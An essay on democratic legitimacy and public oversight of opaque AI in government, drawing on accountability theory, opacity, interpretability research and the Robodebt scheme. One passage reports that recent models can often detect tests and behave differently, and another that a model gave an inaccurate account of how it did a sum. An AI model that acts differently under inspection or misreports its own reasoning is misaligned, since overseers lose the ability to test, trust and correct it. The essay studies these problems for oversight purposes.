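# Can Public Oversight Survive When AI Makes Key Systems Incomprehensible?

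## Public oversight, legitimacy and AI systems that are hard to understand

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of citizens to learn what an AI system does, judge it, and change or stop it. Citizens can do this directly or through parliaments, courts, regulators and the press. Governments now use AI to help with benefit claims, police investigations and medical care, and few people, if any, can follow how some of these systems work.

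Suppose a welfare office turns down a woman's claim for disability support after an AI system scores it. She asks her caseworker why, but he can see only the score. He sends her to the ministry, which passes her question to the company that supplied the software. The company's engineers can produce the code, the training data and the test results, but they cannot explain why her claim got that score. A whole country can end up in her position. An AI system might run its power grid quite well for years without any minister, inspector or engineer being able to explain a particular choice.

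A democracy can perhaps legitimately govern through AI systems its public cannot understand, provided there are substitutes for that understanding, such as appeals, inspections and experts whom people have good reason to trust. Democracies have faced a version of this problem before, since most citizens cannot follow the work of a central bank or a medicines regulator either.

### Accountability as a relation

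Oversight leans heavily on accountability, a word that officials use so loosely that it can mean almost any sort of good government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gave it a narrower meaning. For Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, accountability is a relation between an actor (an official, a ministry, an agency) and a forum (a court, a parliament, an audit office, even a journalist). It has three parts:

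- **Information.** The actor must tell the forum what it did, and often must explain and justify it.
- **Debate.** The forum can question the actor, and can dispute both the information and the conduct.
- **Consequences.** The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may suffer for it, through a fine, a forced resignation, a veto or plain bad publicity.

For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if no one imposes them. They can also come from someone other than the forum. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anybody, but a parliament can take up their findings and press the minister. Publishing information does not amount to accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what an agency publishes. Accountability also concerns past conduct, while public oversight is wider and includes the power to forbid a system before anyone uses it.

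When a welfare office refuses a claim, it must still account for the decision, whatever software it uses. It can tell a tribunal that the claimant's score was low and hand over the file, but if it cannot explain why the score was low, debate stops there. The tribunal can still overturn the refusal. Tony Rost (2026) generalises from this split in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, arguing that the information part of accountability needs a forum that understands the conduct in front of it, while the judgement part needs only a forum with power.

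### Legitimacy, legality and approval

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of an exercise of power. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, frame the underlying question as why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. Philosophers and social scientists use the word in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) labels normative and descriptive. A government is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the descriptive sense if its people believe that it does. Here, "legitimacy" always has the normative sense, and "perceived legitimacy" means the belief, which researchers can measure with surveys and experiments.

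A system can be legal and popular without being legitimate. A ministry may have a valid statute that lets it score claimants by computer, and most voters may like the scheme, perhaps because they expect it to catch cheats. Neither fact settles whether the ministry acts rightfully when it refuses a woman's claim and cannot tell her why.

Political scientists commonly trace legitimacy to three sources. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput, meaning what happens between the two.

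Input legitimacy comes from who decides. The claimant can vote for the parliament that wrote the benefit law, which gives her a reason to accept it. That reason is weaker if a contractor chose the scoring model and no elected person looked at it. Output legitimacy comes from good results, which here means paying the right people the right amounts, promptly and at a bearable cost. An AI system could do this very well, and better than tired caseworkers. Throughput legitimacy comes from how the process runs, which here means whether the office gives her notice and reasons, treats her like other claimants, and offers an appeal to someone with the authority to change the result.

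An elected government can still lack the legitimacy that comes from good results. In 2020 the United Kingdom used an algorithm to estimate grades for pupils whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and it unfairly favoured private school pupils. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites that case alongside Robodebt, an Australian scheme that generated false debts against benefit recipients. Elected governments ran both schemes, and both produced bad results. Neither used a neural network, and a competent statistician could have understood either of them. Public bodies can therefore do serious damage even with automated systems that people are able to understand. Systems that are harder to understand add to that problem and make it more difficult to notice.

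### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque to an observer who cannot see or follow its workings. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in algorithms, and the legal scholar John Danaher reviewed them the same year in *What's happening inside the black box*, a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The distinction is useful because each cause needs a different remedy.

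Secrecy is the simplest cause of opacity. The operator understands the system but keeps its workings secret, either to protect a commercial asset or to stop people from gaming the result. For example, some American courts consult COMPAS, a statistical model, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost points out that anyone with statistical training could assess it if trade-secret law did not prevent them. Legislators can remove that obstacle by requiring disclosure or by sending in auditors who keep the information confidential, which Danaher compares to the way regulators already examine medicines.

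Lack of technical skill is another cause of opacity. A ministry could publish every line of its benefits software, and most claimants would still not understand it because they do not read code. Elected overseers often lack the technical knowledge they need too. Alan Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026), recalls that in 2008 few British members of parliament understood the financial derivatives behind the crash, nor did regulators or bank boards. The people who understood them worked inside the firms. Better teaching, specialist journalists and expert staff for parliaments all help with this kind of opacity.

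Burrell's remaining cause of opacity is the nature of machine learning, in which a computer works out its own method from examples. A spam filter trained on many messages may take account of thousands of features of each new one. Its makers can see that it catches spam but may be unable to state the rule it applies, because nobody formulated one. Danaher notes that very large conventional programs, patched together by many teams over the years, can also become hard to understand in this way. Neither openness nor education fixes this problem. Danaher's only remedy is to redesign the system without the opaque part, which he admits is difficult once the system is in use.

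A system is incomprehensible when no human can follow its workings even after full disclosure. Incomprehensibility has degrees. A person may understand what a system is for, or what it tends to do, without understanding how it does it.

### Why a neural network is not a list of rules

Most of the AI systems behind the current debate are neural networks, so it helps to know what the welfare office's engineers see when they inspect one.

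An older benefits program is a list of rules that someone wrote down. One rule might be that the office refuses a claim if monthly income is above 1,200 euros. The claimant's lawyer can find that rule and ask who wrote it and under which section of the law.

A neural network contains no such line. It is a long calculation made of many small units. Each unit multiplies each incoming number x by an adjustable weight w, adds up the results and another adjustable number b, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). That output goes on to further units, layer after layer, until the last layer gives the score.

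Engineers choose the layout of a neural network's units, but training sets the weights. Engineers start with random weights, feed in past cases, and measure how far the network's answers are from the recorded ones. A standard procedure then shifts every weight in the direction that makes the error a little smaller. After many rounds the answers are good, and the weights are whatever numbers the process left behind. A large network has billions of them.

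When an AI model scores a benefits claim, the claimant's income may affect her score through thousands of weights at once, combined with her age, her work history and the phrasing of her doctor's letter. The same weights are used to score every other claimant. An engineer can print out every weight and recompute her refusal step by step, which gives a complete record of how the model produced the score. But that record does not give a tribunal anything it would recognise as a reason, such as "her doctor's letter did not cover the right period".

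### How far governments have gone by late 2026

The most detailed official figures come from the United States, where federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for these lists, published the latest inventory on 14 April 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), it lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies for 2025, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. The 2024 total was 1,757, so growth would be 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts growth at 69% because it uses a larger total for 2024.

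Some of the rise comes from how uses are reported, since agencies report their own and the budget office has clarified what they should include. NASA's count also distorts the total. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reports that NASA listed 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260%, which implies fewer than 20 the year before. But the number of uses was already rising. In an audit for Congress, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office counted 571 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024.

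The total of 3,611 includes chatbots and document summaries as well as systems that affect people's rights. A more relevant number for public oversight is the 445 uses that agencies labelled "high-impact" in 2025, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Agencies must report how they tested such a system, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of this required information. It also found that agencies had removed 32 uses from the sensitive category since the previous year, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI no longer counted as the principal basis for a decision. Contractors had helped to build 72% of the deployed systems whose origin agencies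 disclosed, so the welfare claimant could realistically be sent from caseworker to ministry to supplier.

Britain has no comparable total. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in government use (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Public bodies do describe individual tools and their purposes on a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. There were 59 published records in May 2025, according to the government's data blog (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Government policy requires publication, though no statute does. A team that wants money for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing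 a record.

The Netherlands runs a larger register. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 algorithm descriptions from the public sector in June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Coverage is uneven, as Amsterdam has published 69 descriptions while many smaller municipalities have not joined.

These numbers include only what public bodies chose or managed to report, so they are lower bounds. They also measure transparency in Bovens's sense. A register entry lets the claimant discover that a scoring tool exists, but institutions outside the register determine whether anyone must answer her questions about it.

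### What the builders can check

If nobody can determine an AI system's reasons from its weights, the obvious alternative is to test its behavior. Developers and government institutes do this on a large scale, but the tests have two weaknesses that directly affect oversight.

A test can show that a model has an ability but can't rule one out, since a different prompt or a longer attempt might have revealed it. Rost contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as skilled as the engineers who run the plant.

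The other, newer weakness is that recent models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, with accuracy that Rost puts close to 80%, and adjust their behaviour accordingly. An inspector with the weights and the complete training logs may therefore still be unable to work out how the model will behave in service. Rost calls this adversarial opacity, and it lies outside Burrell's scheme because inspection changes what the inspector sees. His wider ranking of oversight regimes rests on one analyst's ratings and deserves some caution, but others share his concern about testing. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) makes the same complaint about official reliance on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and Osborne and Barez's *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026) calls better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI an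 urgent need.

### Two rival answers

On one view of legitimacy, a government may bind people only by decisions whose grounds they, or at least someone accountable to them, can understand. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University (UNU) takes this view in UNU's *Rational Opacity* (2026), arguing that even the statistically best decision may be unjust when nobody can explain it, challenge it or take responsibility for it. A welfare office that accepted this would have to abandon its scoring system, or replace it with one that gives real reasons, even if the opaque system made fewer mistakes.

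The rival answer is that legitimacy can rest on substitutes for public understanding. These include procedural safeguards (required steps such as notice, a hearing or an appeal), audits (examinations against a stated standard by someone other than the operator) and trusted intermediaries, whom the public relies on to examine what it cannot. Defenders of this answer can point to independent expert agencies and to regulators' ability to shut down a system without knowing how it works inside. On their account, the claimant needs a tribunal that can reverse the refusal and an auditor who has checked how often the system gets cases like hers wrong, but neither she nor the tribunal needs to understand the system's weights.

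The two camps agree more than they appear to. The remedies in Marwala's UNU essay include audits that regulators are equipped to carry out and clear rules on who is responsible for errors, which a defender of substitutes would gladly accept. They disagree about whether an audit or an appeal can still be effective when the auditor and the judge understand the system no better than the claimant does.

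## What it means for the public to comprehend a system

Someone can understand one aspect of a system without understanding the others. A voter may know why the welfare office scores claims but not how it calculates the scores, while an engineer may be able to recompute a score without knowing why the ministry wanted it. Anyone who demands that the public comprehend a system therefore has to specify who should understand what.

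There are at least five things to comprehend:

- the system's purpose and value choices, such as whether the office would rather overpay some people or wrongly refuse others
- its rule or objective, meaning the test it applies or, in machine learning, the target that training pushed it towards
- the reasons for one decision, such as why the office refused this woman's claim
- its internal mechanism, the steps that turn inputs into an output
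- its record of results, such as how many refusals a tribunal later reversed

People can know that a system works without knowing how it works. A drug trial, for example, can show that a medicine works when nobody knows how. Danaher's argument that opaque algorithms threaten legitimate government is mostly about how decisions are made, so a good record of results would not answer it.

Every citizen might comprehend a system, or elected representatives might, or some independent experts, or nobody. Representatives are often no better informed than other citizens, but they have staff and can demand documents. The experts must be independent because the supplier's engineers are among the people the public is trying to oversee.

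Few citizens ever look up the rules that govern them, so what everyone actually knows would be an unreasonable standard. The table below shows the widest group of people who could work out each item with reasonable effort if the operator disclosed everything.

| System | Purpose and value choices | Rule or objective | Reasons for one decision | Internal mechanism | Record of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
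| Three-line eligibility rule | Every citizen | Every citizen | Every citizen | Every citizen | Every citizen |
| Tax code | Every citizen, in outline | Experts, each for a part | Every citizen, perhaps with an adviser | Experts, each for a part | Representatives, with expert staff |
| Human judge | Every citizen | Every citizen, perhaps with a lawyer | Every citizen, from the written judgment | Nobody | Experts |
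| Neural network with published weights | Every citizen | Every citizen for the training target, nobody for the full method it learned | Experts, in part | Nobody | Experts |
| Service run by many AI agents | Every citizen, in outline | Experts, agent by agent | Often nobody | Nobody | Experts, if the operator keeps logs |

Some of these entries are debatable, and even the easiest row has a complication. Suppose a town pays a heating grant to anyone who lives there, is over 65 and has an income below 1,200 euros a month. Everybody can understand that rule, but they would need the council's debates to learn why it chose 1,200 euros over 1,400, and a survey to learn how many pensioners qualify and never apply.

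Probably nobody has read a large country's tax code from end to end, and its clauses interact in ways that surprise the people who drafted them. Most democracies accept this. A taxpayer who gets an unexpected bill can find the clause behind it, or pay someone to find it, and can argue about what the clause means. Thousands of accountants, officials and judges each understand some of the code, and every part is understood by at least one of them.

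Anyone can look up any part of the tax code or of a neural network with published weights, though nobody can take in all of either. But a single weight, say 0.0372, means nothing to a reader, unlike a clause of the tax code. The public can still understand and dispute what a network was trained to do. If the ministry trained its model to match its caseworkers' past decisions, it can say so in one sentence, and any citizen can object that those caseworkers were too harsh on people with mental illness. Citizens don't need the weights to make this objection, because it is a political objection to a value choice.

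### When many agents run a service

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, planning, using software tools and checking the outcome before it continues. A welfare office might use one agent to extract facts from medical letters, another to check income, another to draft decisions and another to answer claimants. If each passes its work to the next, an independent expert could examine each agent separately and still not know why the office refused a particular claim.

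The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, studied systems of linked AI agents for the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that linked agents can produce behaviour that no single agent's design fully predicts. Good records are enough to find who or what caused an outcome when only one agent is involved, but with many agents investigators may have to reconstruct a long chain of actions, and some failures have no single faulty step. The messages that agents exchange can also drift into forms that people cannot read.

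Human organisations also produce outcomes that no employee intended, and they use safeguards such as audit trails and a ban on one person both proposing and approving a payment. Reid and colleagues think many of these safeguards would work for AI agents too. They are less hopeful about speed, because a failure can spread through linked agents before anyone can step in.

This row of the table is still mostly about the future. Reid and colleagues concluded from interviews with Australian companies that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across their business. The main exception was programming tools, which split work among several agents.

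### Whether AI faces a double standard

A judge gives written reasons for a sentence, but no one can look inside her mind to check whether those reasons led to it. If people accept this from a judge, it may be unfair to demand more from a machine.

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds and find financial reasons for the decision afterwards. Research suggests that prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as jurors, even when they try hard to be impartial. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth, so much of what decides a case goes unreviewed.

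Zerilli and colleagues argue that human deciders give people a short statement of which factors counted and roughly how much. Software can supply something comparable. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that she would have had the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the required transparency should rise with the stakes of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. They allow for a stricter standard if AI becomes much more accurate and less biased than people, since it might then be worth making machines as good as they can be.

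The philosopher Scott Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if a machine is as transparent as a judge, what remains hidden may be more dangerous in the machine. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar conditions, so their hidden workings are fairly stable and similar from person to person. AI systems differ in their data and goals, and they change quickly. A racially prejudiced official is prejudiced in familiar ways, so lawyers know what to look for. Hill worries that an opaque model could produce new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them.

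Hill probably overstates how uniform people are, given that two judges can pass very different sentences for the same offence. A ministry can also test a model on a hundred thousand old cases, which it could not do with a judge. But tests cannot rule out failures that nobody thought to look for, which are the ones that worry Hill. Long experience of human error is useful, and there is no equivalent for a new model.

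The insurance example is also easier to explain than most cases involving AI would be, because "driving at night" is an input with a name. A neural network may combine its inputs in ways that have no name, and a list of factors would then leave out much of how it reached its result.

Written reasons also let people check and predict a judge's decisions, which has little to do with revealing her psychology. If she writes that she refused a claim because the applicant missed the deadline, a higher court can check the date, and the next applicant's lawyer can expect her to treat a similar case the same way. An explanation that software attaches to a model's output gives the lawyer much less to rely on, unless someone has established that it describes what the model actually does.

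### How far researchers can read a model

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the output. A plausible explanation may be unfaithful, and a tribunal would have trouble detecting this by reading it.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside AI models. They commonly start by running a model on many texts and recording how strongly its internal units respond. They then look for patterns, known as features, that appear whenever the text concerns something recognisable, such as a city or a coding error. To check that a feature matters, they suppress or strengthen it and see whether the output changes as they predicted. In some cases they can also trace how features affect one another as the model produces a particular answer. Specialists still disagree about whether it is better to study individual neurons or patterns spread across many of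 them.

This work has shown that a model's account of itself can be wrong. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

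The same researchers reported that the tracing method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured just part of the computation. Suppressing a feature can show that it contributed to an answer, but cannot rule out other causes.

The methods now work on full-sized commercial models, but Rost (2026) writes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that they extract individual features and do not explain decisions. This claim is a single line in a political theory paper, and Rost warns that the technical literature is moving fast.

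An independent expert might therefore show the welfare claimant's tribunal that a feature associated with out-of-date documents lowered her score, and that suppressing the feature raises it. The tribunal could use that evidence because it can check the date on her doctor's letter. But the expert could not testify that the date fully explained the score. This is why the table lists experts as partly understanding a network's reasons, and lists nobody as understanding its mechanism.

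### Robodebt, a rule that anyone could follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme gives some reason to doubt that the public would be safe even if the research succeeded and every cell in the table read "every citizen".

Australian law based a person's benefit on what she actually earned in each fortnight. Robodebt took her total income over a longer period from tax office data, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and compared the result with what she had reported.

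Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings while she is claiming. Her income for the year is 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The system treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight she claimed.

Suppose, for simplicity, that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Her supposed overpayment is then (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over 13 fortnights. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the bill to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. Averaging is only safe for people with steady earnings, and most people who need benefits for part of a year have irregular earnings.

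A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, which Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the checking of overpayments changed. Before Robodebt, officials selected about 20,000 mismatched files a year, and a compliance officer checked each one, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt set out to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and left recipients to disprove them. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

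The rule was simple, but many of the people it affected never saw it. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Others logged on and correctly confirmed the annual figure, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it. This makes Robodebt an imperfect test of whether comprehension protects people.

Plenty of officials did understand, though. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a ministerial briefing stating that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging, and stated falsely that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.

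The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records loud public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. Ignorance is a poor excuse after that point, yet the government continued the scheme until November 2019. In the Federal Court ruling *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. The tribunal's members could see the flaw without a statistician's help. They could cancel the debt under review, but the department kept issuing others.

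The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to Beach. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also found that the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal work had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

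Evidence of who had known that the scheme was unlawful stayed hidden longest. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a first settlement in 2021, he said the government should have realised that many recipients earn irregularly, but he was not convinced that it had known the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy, according to InDaily's *Judge blasts ‘shameful’ Centrelink robodebt, approves $1.2b settlement* (2021). The Commission then made thousands of internal documents public. Lawyers used them to allege that named officials had known of the illegality or been recklessly indifferent to it. In June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 orders and approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million the government had already paid. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*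 (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

Because averaging is a simple rule, lawyers and tribunal members who examined it could say exactly what was wrong with it and give an example. If a neural network had produced the debts, they would have had to compare a sample of them with payslips, which is slower and requires funding. But the scheme continued through three years of people pointing out the error.

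The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and those on automation would require different people to understand different things. The Commission said departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automated decisions and how the process works. They should also let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms, and people affected should have a clear path to a review. The Commission also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. A plain-language web page would have warned recipients about averaging, but stopping it would have taken a body that could act on what the tribunal already knew.

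## The argument that legitimate government must be comprehensible

Almost anyone could have understood Robodebt's rule, and the scheme still did enormous harm, so a comprehensible government is not necessarily a good one. Several philosophers argue on different grounds that government should be comprehensible. They hold that people have a claim to understand the power that governs them, and that a government wrongs them by ignoring this claim even if its decisions are correct.

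### Danaher's threat of algocracy

John Danaher gave the argument its best-known form. "Algocracy" is his word for government through algorithms that gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape what officials and citizens can do. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses the word neutrally and has fairly ordinary systems in mind, such as software that picks out likely tax evaders. Spelled out, his argument runs:

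1. Public decisions rest increasingly on algorithms.
2. Many of these algorithms are opaque.
3. Opacity prevents people from understanding how their government reaches decisions and from taking an informed part in them.
4. A decision procedure is legitimate only if people can understand it and take part in it.
5. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

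Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Traditional warehouses group similar products, but Amazon's software sends each barcoded item to any shelf with room, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they cannot find anything unless the computer plots their route. Danaher fears that a government could drift into the same position. It would adopt each system for a good reason, such as speed or accuracy, and start with systems that people can follow, but eventually nobody could find their way around the government without the systems.

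Danaher thinks taxpayers need to know more than that the software looks for likely evaders, though they don't need every detail. If a state is to coerce people while respecting them as equals, he thinks, it must let them scrutinise the factors it uses against them. The same reasoning applies if one replies that the workers understand enough because they know what the system is for.

Danaher also doubts that human review would solve the problem. If no one can interpret the system, a reviewer cannot either. If only specialists can, citizens and courts will have to take their word, and few will have the confidence to challenge it. He thinks this would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts, which the American philosopher David Estlund calls epistocracy.

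### Why experts are not automatically in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them, and that some people are better than others at finding them. But he rejects the argument for epistocracy, which concludes that those people should therefore rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but she has no right to order him to stop, or to lock him up if he refuses.

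The doctor lacks a justification for ruling her neighbour. Estlund argues that coercive power over others is legitimate only if it has a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. "Qualified" excludes unreasonable views, such as the view that other people's interests count for nothing. People with qualified views still disagree about religion, morality and who is wise. If a country gave extra votes to university graduates, for example, other citizens could reasonably suspect that graduates share blind spots that outweigh their knowledge.

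*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) repeats Estlund's example of the Pope. Even if the Pope had direct access to God's will and was right, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, because they could not accept that doctrine as a reason.

An opaque AI model is a bit like this Pope, because the welfare claimant cannot examine the grounds for its score. But the ministry can compare the model's past answers with results that people on all sides recognise, such as a medical panel's decision after examining the claimant, and nobody can check the Pope this way. An atheist and a Catholic could both accept "It agreed with the panel 97 times in 100" as a reason, though such track records are much less reliable evidence when a system is far more capable than its checkers.

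Estlund's standard therefore does not establish step 4 of Danaher's argument. It requires an acceptable justification for the power, which need not explain how each decision comes about. In an election by secret ballot, for example, nobody knows why millions of people voted as they did, but the result binds the losers because they can accept the procedure.

Estlund's standard is one of a family of views called public reason, which the American philosopher John Rawls did most to develop. On these views, a state must justify its basic rules by values that reasonable citizens share, such as equal liberty and equality of opportunity, and not by religious or other doctrines on which they differ. Binns applies this idea to algorithms. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan, and the bank defends the software by pointing to its past success, but the applicant says she doesn't trust machine learning.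 Accountability would be a formality if the bank's standards settled the dispute, but if hers did, anyone could veto even the most accurate and careful system. Binns proposes that both sides appeal to principles neither could reasonably reject.

This limits the kinds of reason a ministry may give, but it does not require anyone to understand a neural network. Its test is what reasonable people would accept, which can leave actual people with little to do. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects that citizens become passive recipients of justifications, and wants officials to defend their systems in public, where citizens can dispute the reasons and remove those responsible.

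### Publicity and the right to explanation

Public reason mostly concerns how laws are made, while the welfare claimant's complaint is about how an office applied one. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, whose work *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) discusses, make an argument that fits her case better. They argue that officials have authority because they carry out laws made by an elected parliament. Citizens can check that officials do so only if the officials give reasons linking the law and the facts to the result, and the people affected can access those reasons, a requirement known as the principle of publicity.

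Suppose the law gives support to anyone too ill to work. A caseworker who refuses a woman because her doctor expects her to recover by March has applied the law to her, perhaps wrongly. If a model refuses her because her file resembles those of people refused in the past, the statistical similarity may well be reliable, but she can't learn from it which condition of the law she failed to meet.

The argument rests on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea that people need to be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. People disagree about justice and tend to misjudge one another's interests, so citizens cannot assume that officials have considered their interests fairly. Being able to see this matters most where software replaces a decision that used to come with reasons. It matters less when a water company uses a model to choose which pipes to inspect, because the model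 does not replace a decision of that kind.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from what people need to do for themselves. One of her examples is a teacher-rating system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009. The city used its scores to help decide whom to fire, but teachers could find nobody to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

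Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning their lives to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. She argues that this interest is strong enough to ground a right to explanation in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. These include welfare offices and probably credit systems. Some laws already contain rights to explanation, but hers is a moral claim that would hold without them.

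People need two kinds of explanation to exercise this right. One gives the rule and the main reasons for it, so that a teacher can argue that the rule is bad or that the city misapplied it. The other describes what people generally have to do to meet the rule. Neither requires a record of how the software produced a particular score. Vredenburgh points out that knowing the general method was enough in the Robodebt case, because a recipient who learned about averaging could show that her own debt was wrong.

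A short explanation may be too crude to use, a detailed one may be unreadable without an expert's help, and tailoring one to each person would be very expensive. To address these problems, Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people use them. Caseworkers used to do much of this. After Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had no caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

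Vredenburgh is more optimistic about explaining complex software than the evidence on neural networks allows. She suggests building a simpler model that gives similar answers and using its rules as the explanation. But a simpler model can agree with the original in most cases and still reach its answers differently, and the welfare claimant's case may be one where the two models give different answers. As a fallback, when the stakes are high and an institution is punishing people or withholding things they are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. She allows looser explanations for benefits that people compete for.

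In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no such right in most cases, because the explanations they ask for are often unnecessary, impossible to provide, or a worse way of protecting them than the alternatives. They also think it arbitrary to demand more justification for automated decisions than for other policies that rely on difficult science. For example, few people would say that a health ministry that uses epidemiological models to set a vaccination schedule owes every parent an explanation of the equations.

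The comparison works for the vaccination schedule but less well for the welfare claimant. The schedule applies to everyone, while the welfare office has made a finding about her, as a court does, and courts usually give reasons. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a general right. That may be true across all uses of algorithms, but such cases are probably more common among people whom a welfare office has wrongly refused.

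### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

Danaher's argument treats opacity as damaging to legitimacy regardless of its consequences. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues instead that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties that officials owe the public.

When an opaque system refuses the woman's claim, she cannot learn the grounds and so loses her chance to correct a mistake. An equally opaque system might switch power lines on and off to balance the electricity grid. Nobody could explain a particular switch, but nobody would lose a right to a hearing over it either. Few people would call the grid system illegitimate merely because it is opaque, and Volkov's account explains why. It also implies that a government could make an opaque system legitimate by protecting the relevant rights in some other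 way.

Volkov also suggests that algorithmic decision-makers are not bound by these duties in the way human rulers are, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. This might be true of a state with no people in charge, though it would be odd if such a state were easier to justify than an ordinary one. The point matters little for present governments, because a ministry that installs scoring software still makes the decisions and owes claimants whatever it owed them before.

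Abiri more bluntly calls opacity "a legitimacy defect". But Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, and argues that people who get no reasons see even correct decisions as arbitrary. If so, governments have a practical motive to explain their decisions, but that wouldn't show that unexplained decisions are wrongful. When nobody can explain individual decisions, Abiri also accepts substitutes, including published principles for the whole system, short letters giving reasons in serious cases, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed.

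### What voters understand already

Another problem with step 4 of Danaher's argument is that it may imply no government has ever been legitimate. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, approaches this problem from both sides.

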